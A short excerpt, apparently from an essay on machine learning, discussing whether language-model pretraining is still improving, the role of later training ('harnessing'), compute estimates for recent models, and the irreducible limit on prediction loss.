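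Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, suggests that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge, which fits most of this evidence. Pachocki's term "harnessing" is compatible with this view if the term includes gains as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3. "Harnessing" describes InstructGPT better than o3, because InstructGPT's training mainly got GPT-3 to attempt the task.

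Brown and colleagues were right that prediction would need to be supplemented, and the most capable models now have a great deal of later training. They were less clearly right about limits, since prediction has kept improving, although not only through scale. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, which is at most about 300 times what GPT-3 used and much less than outsiders had estimated, so better methods must account for part of the progress. A limit does exist, because no model can predict with certainty which of several reasonable names a programmer will give a variable, and the loss can't fall below the level set by that uncertainty. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where this limit lies for OpenAI's test data, or what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do.
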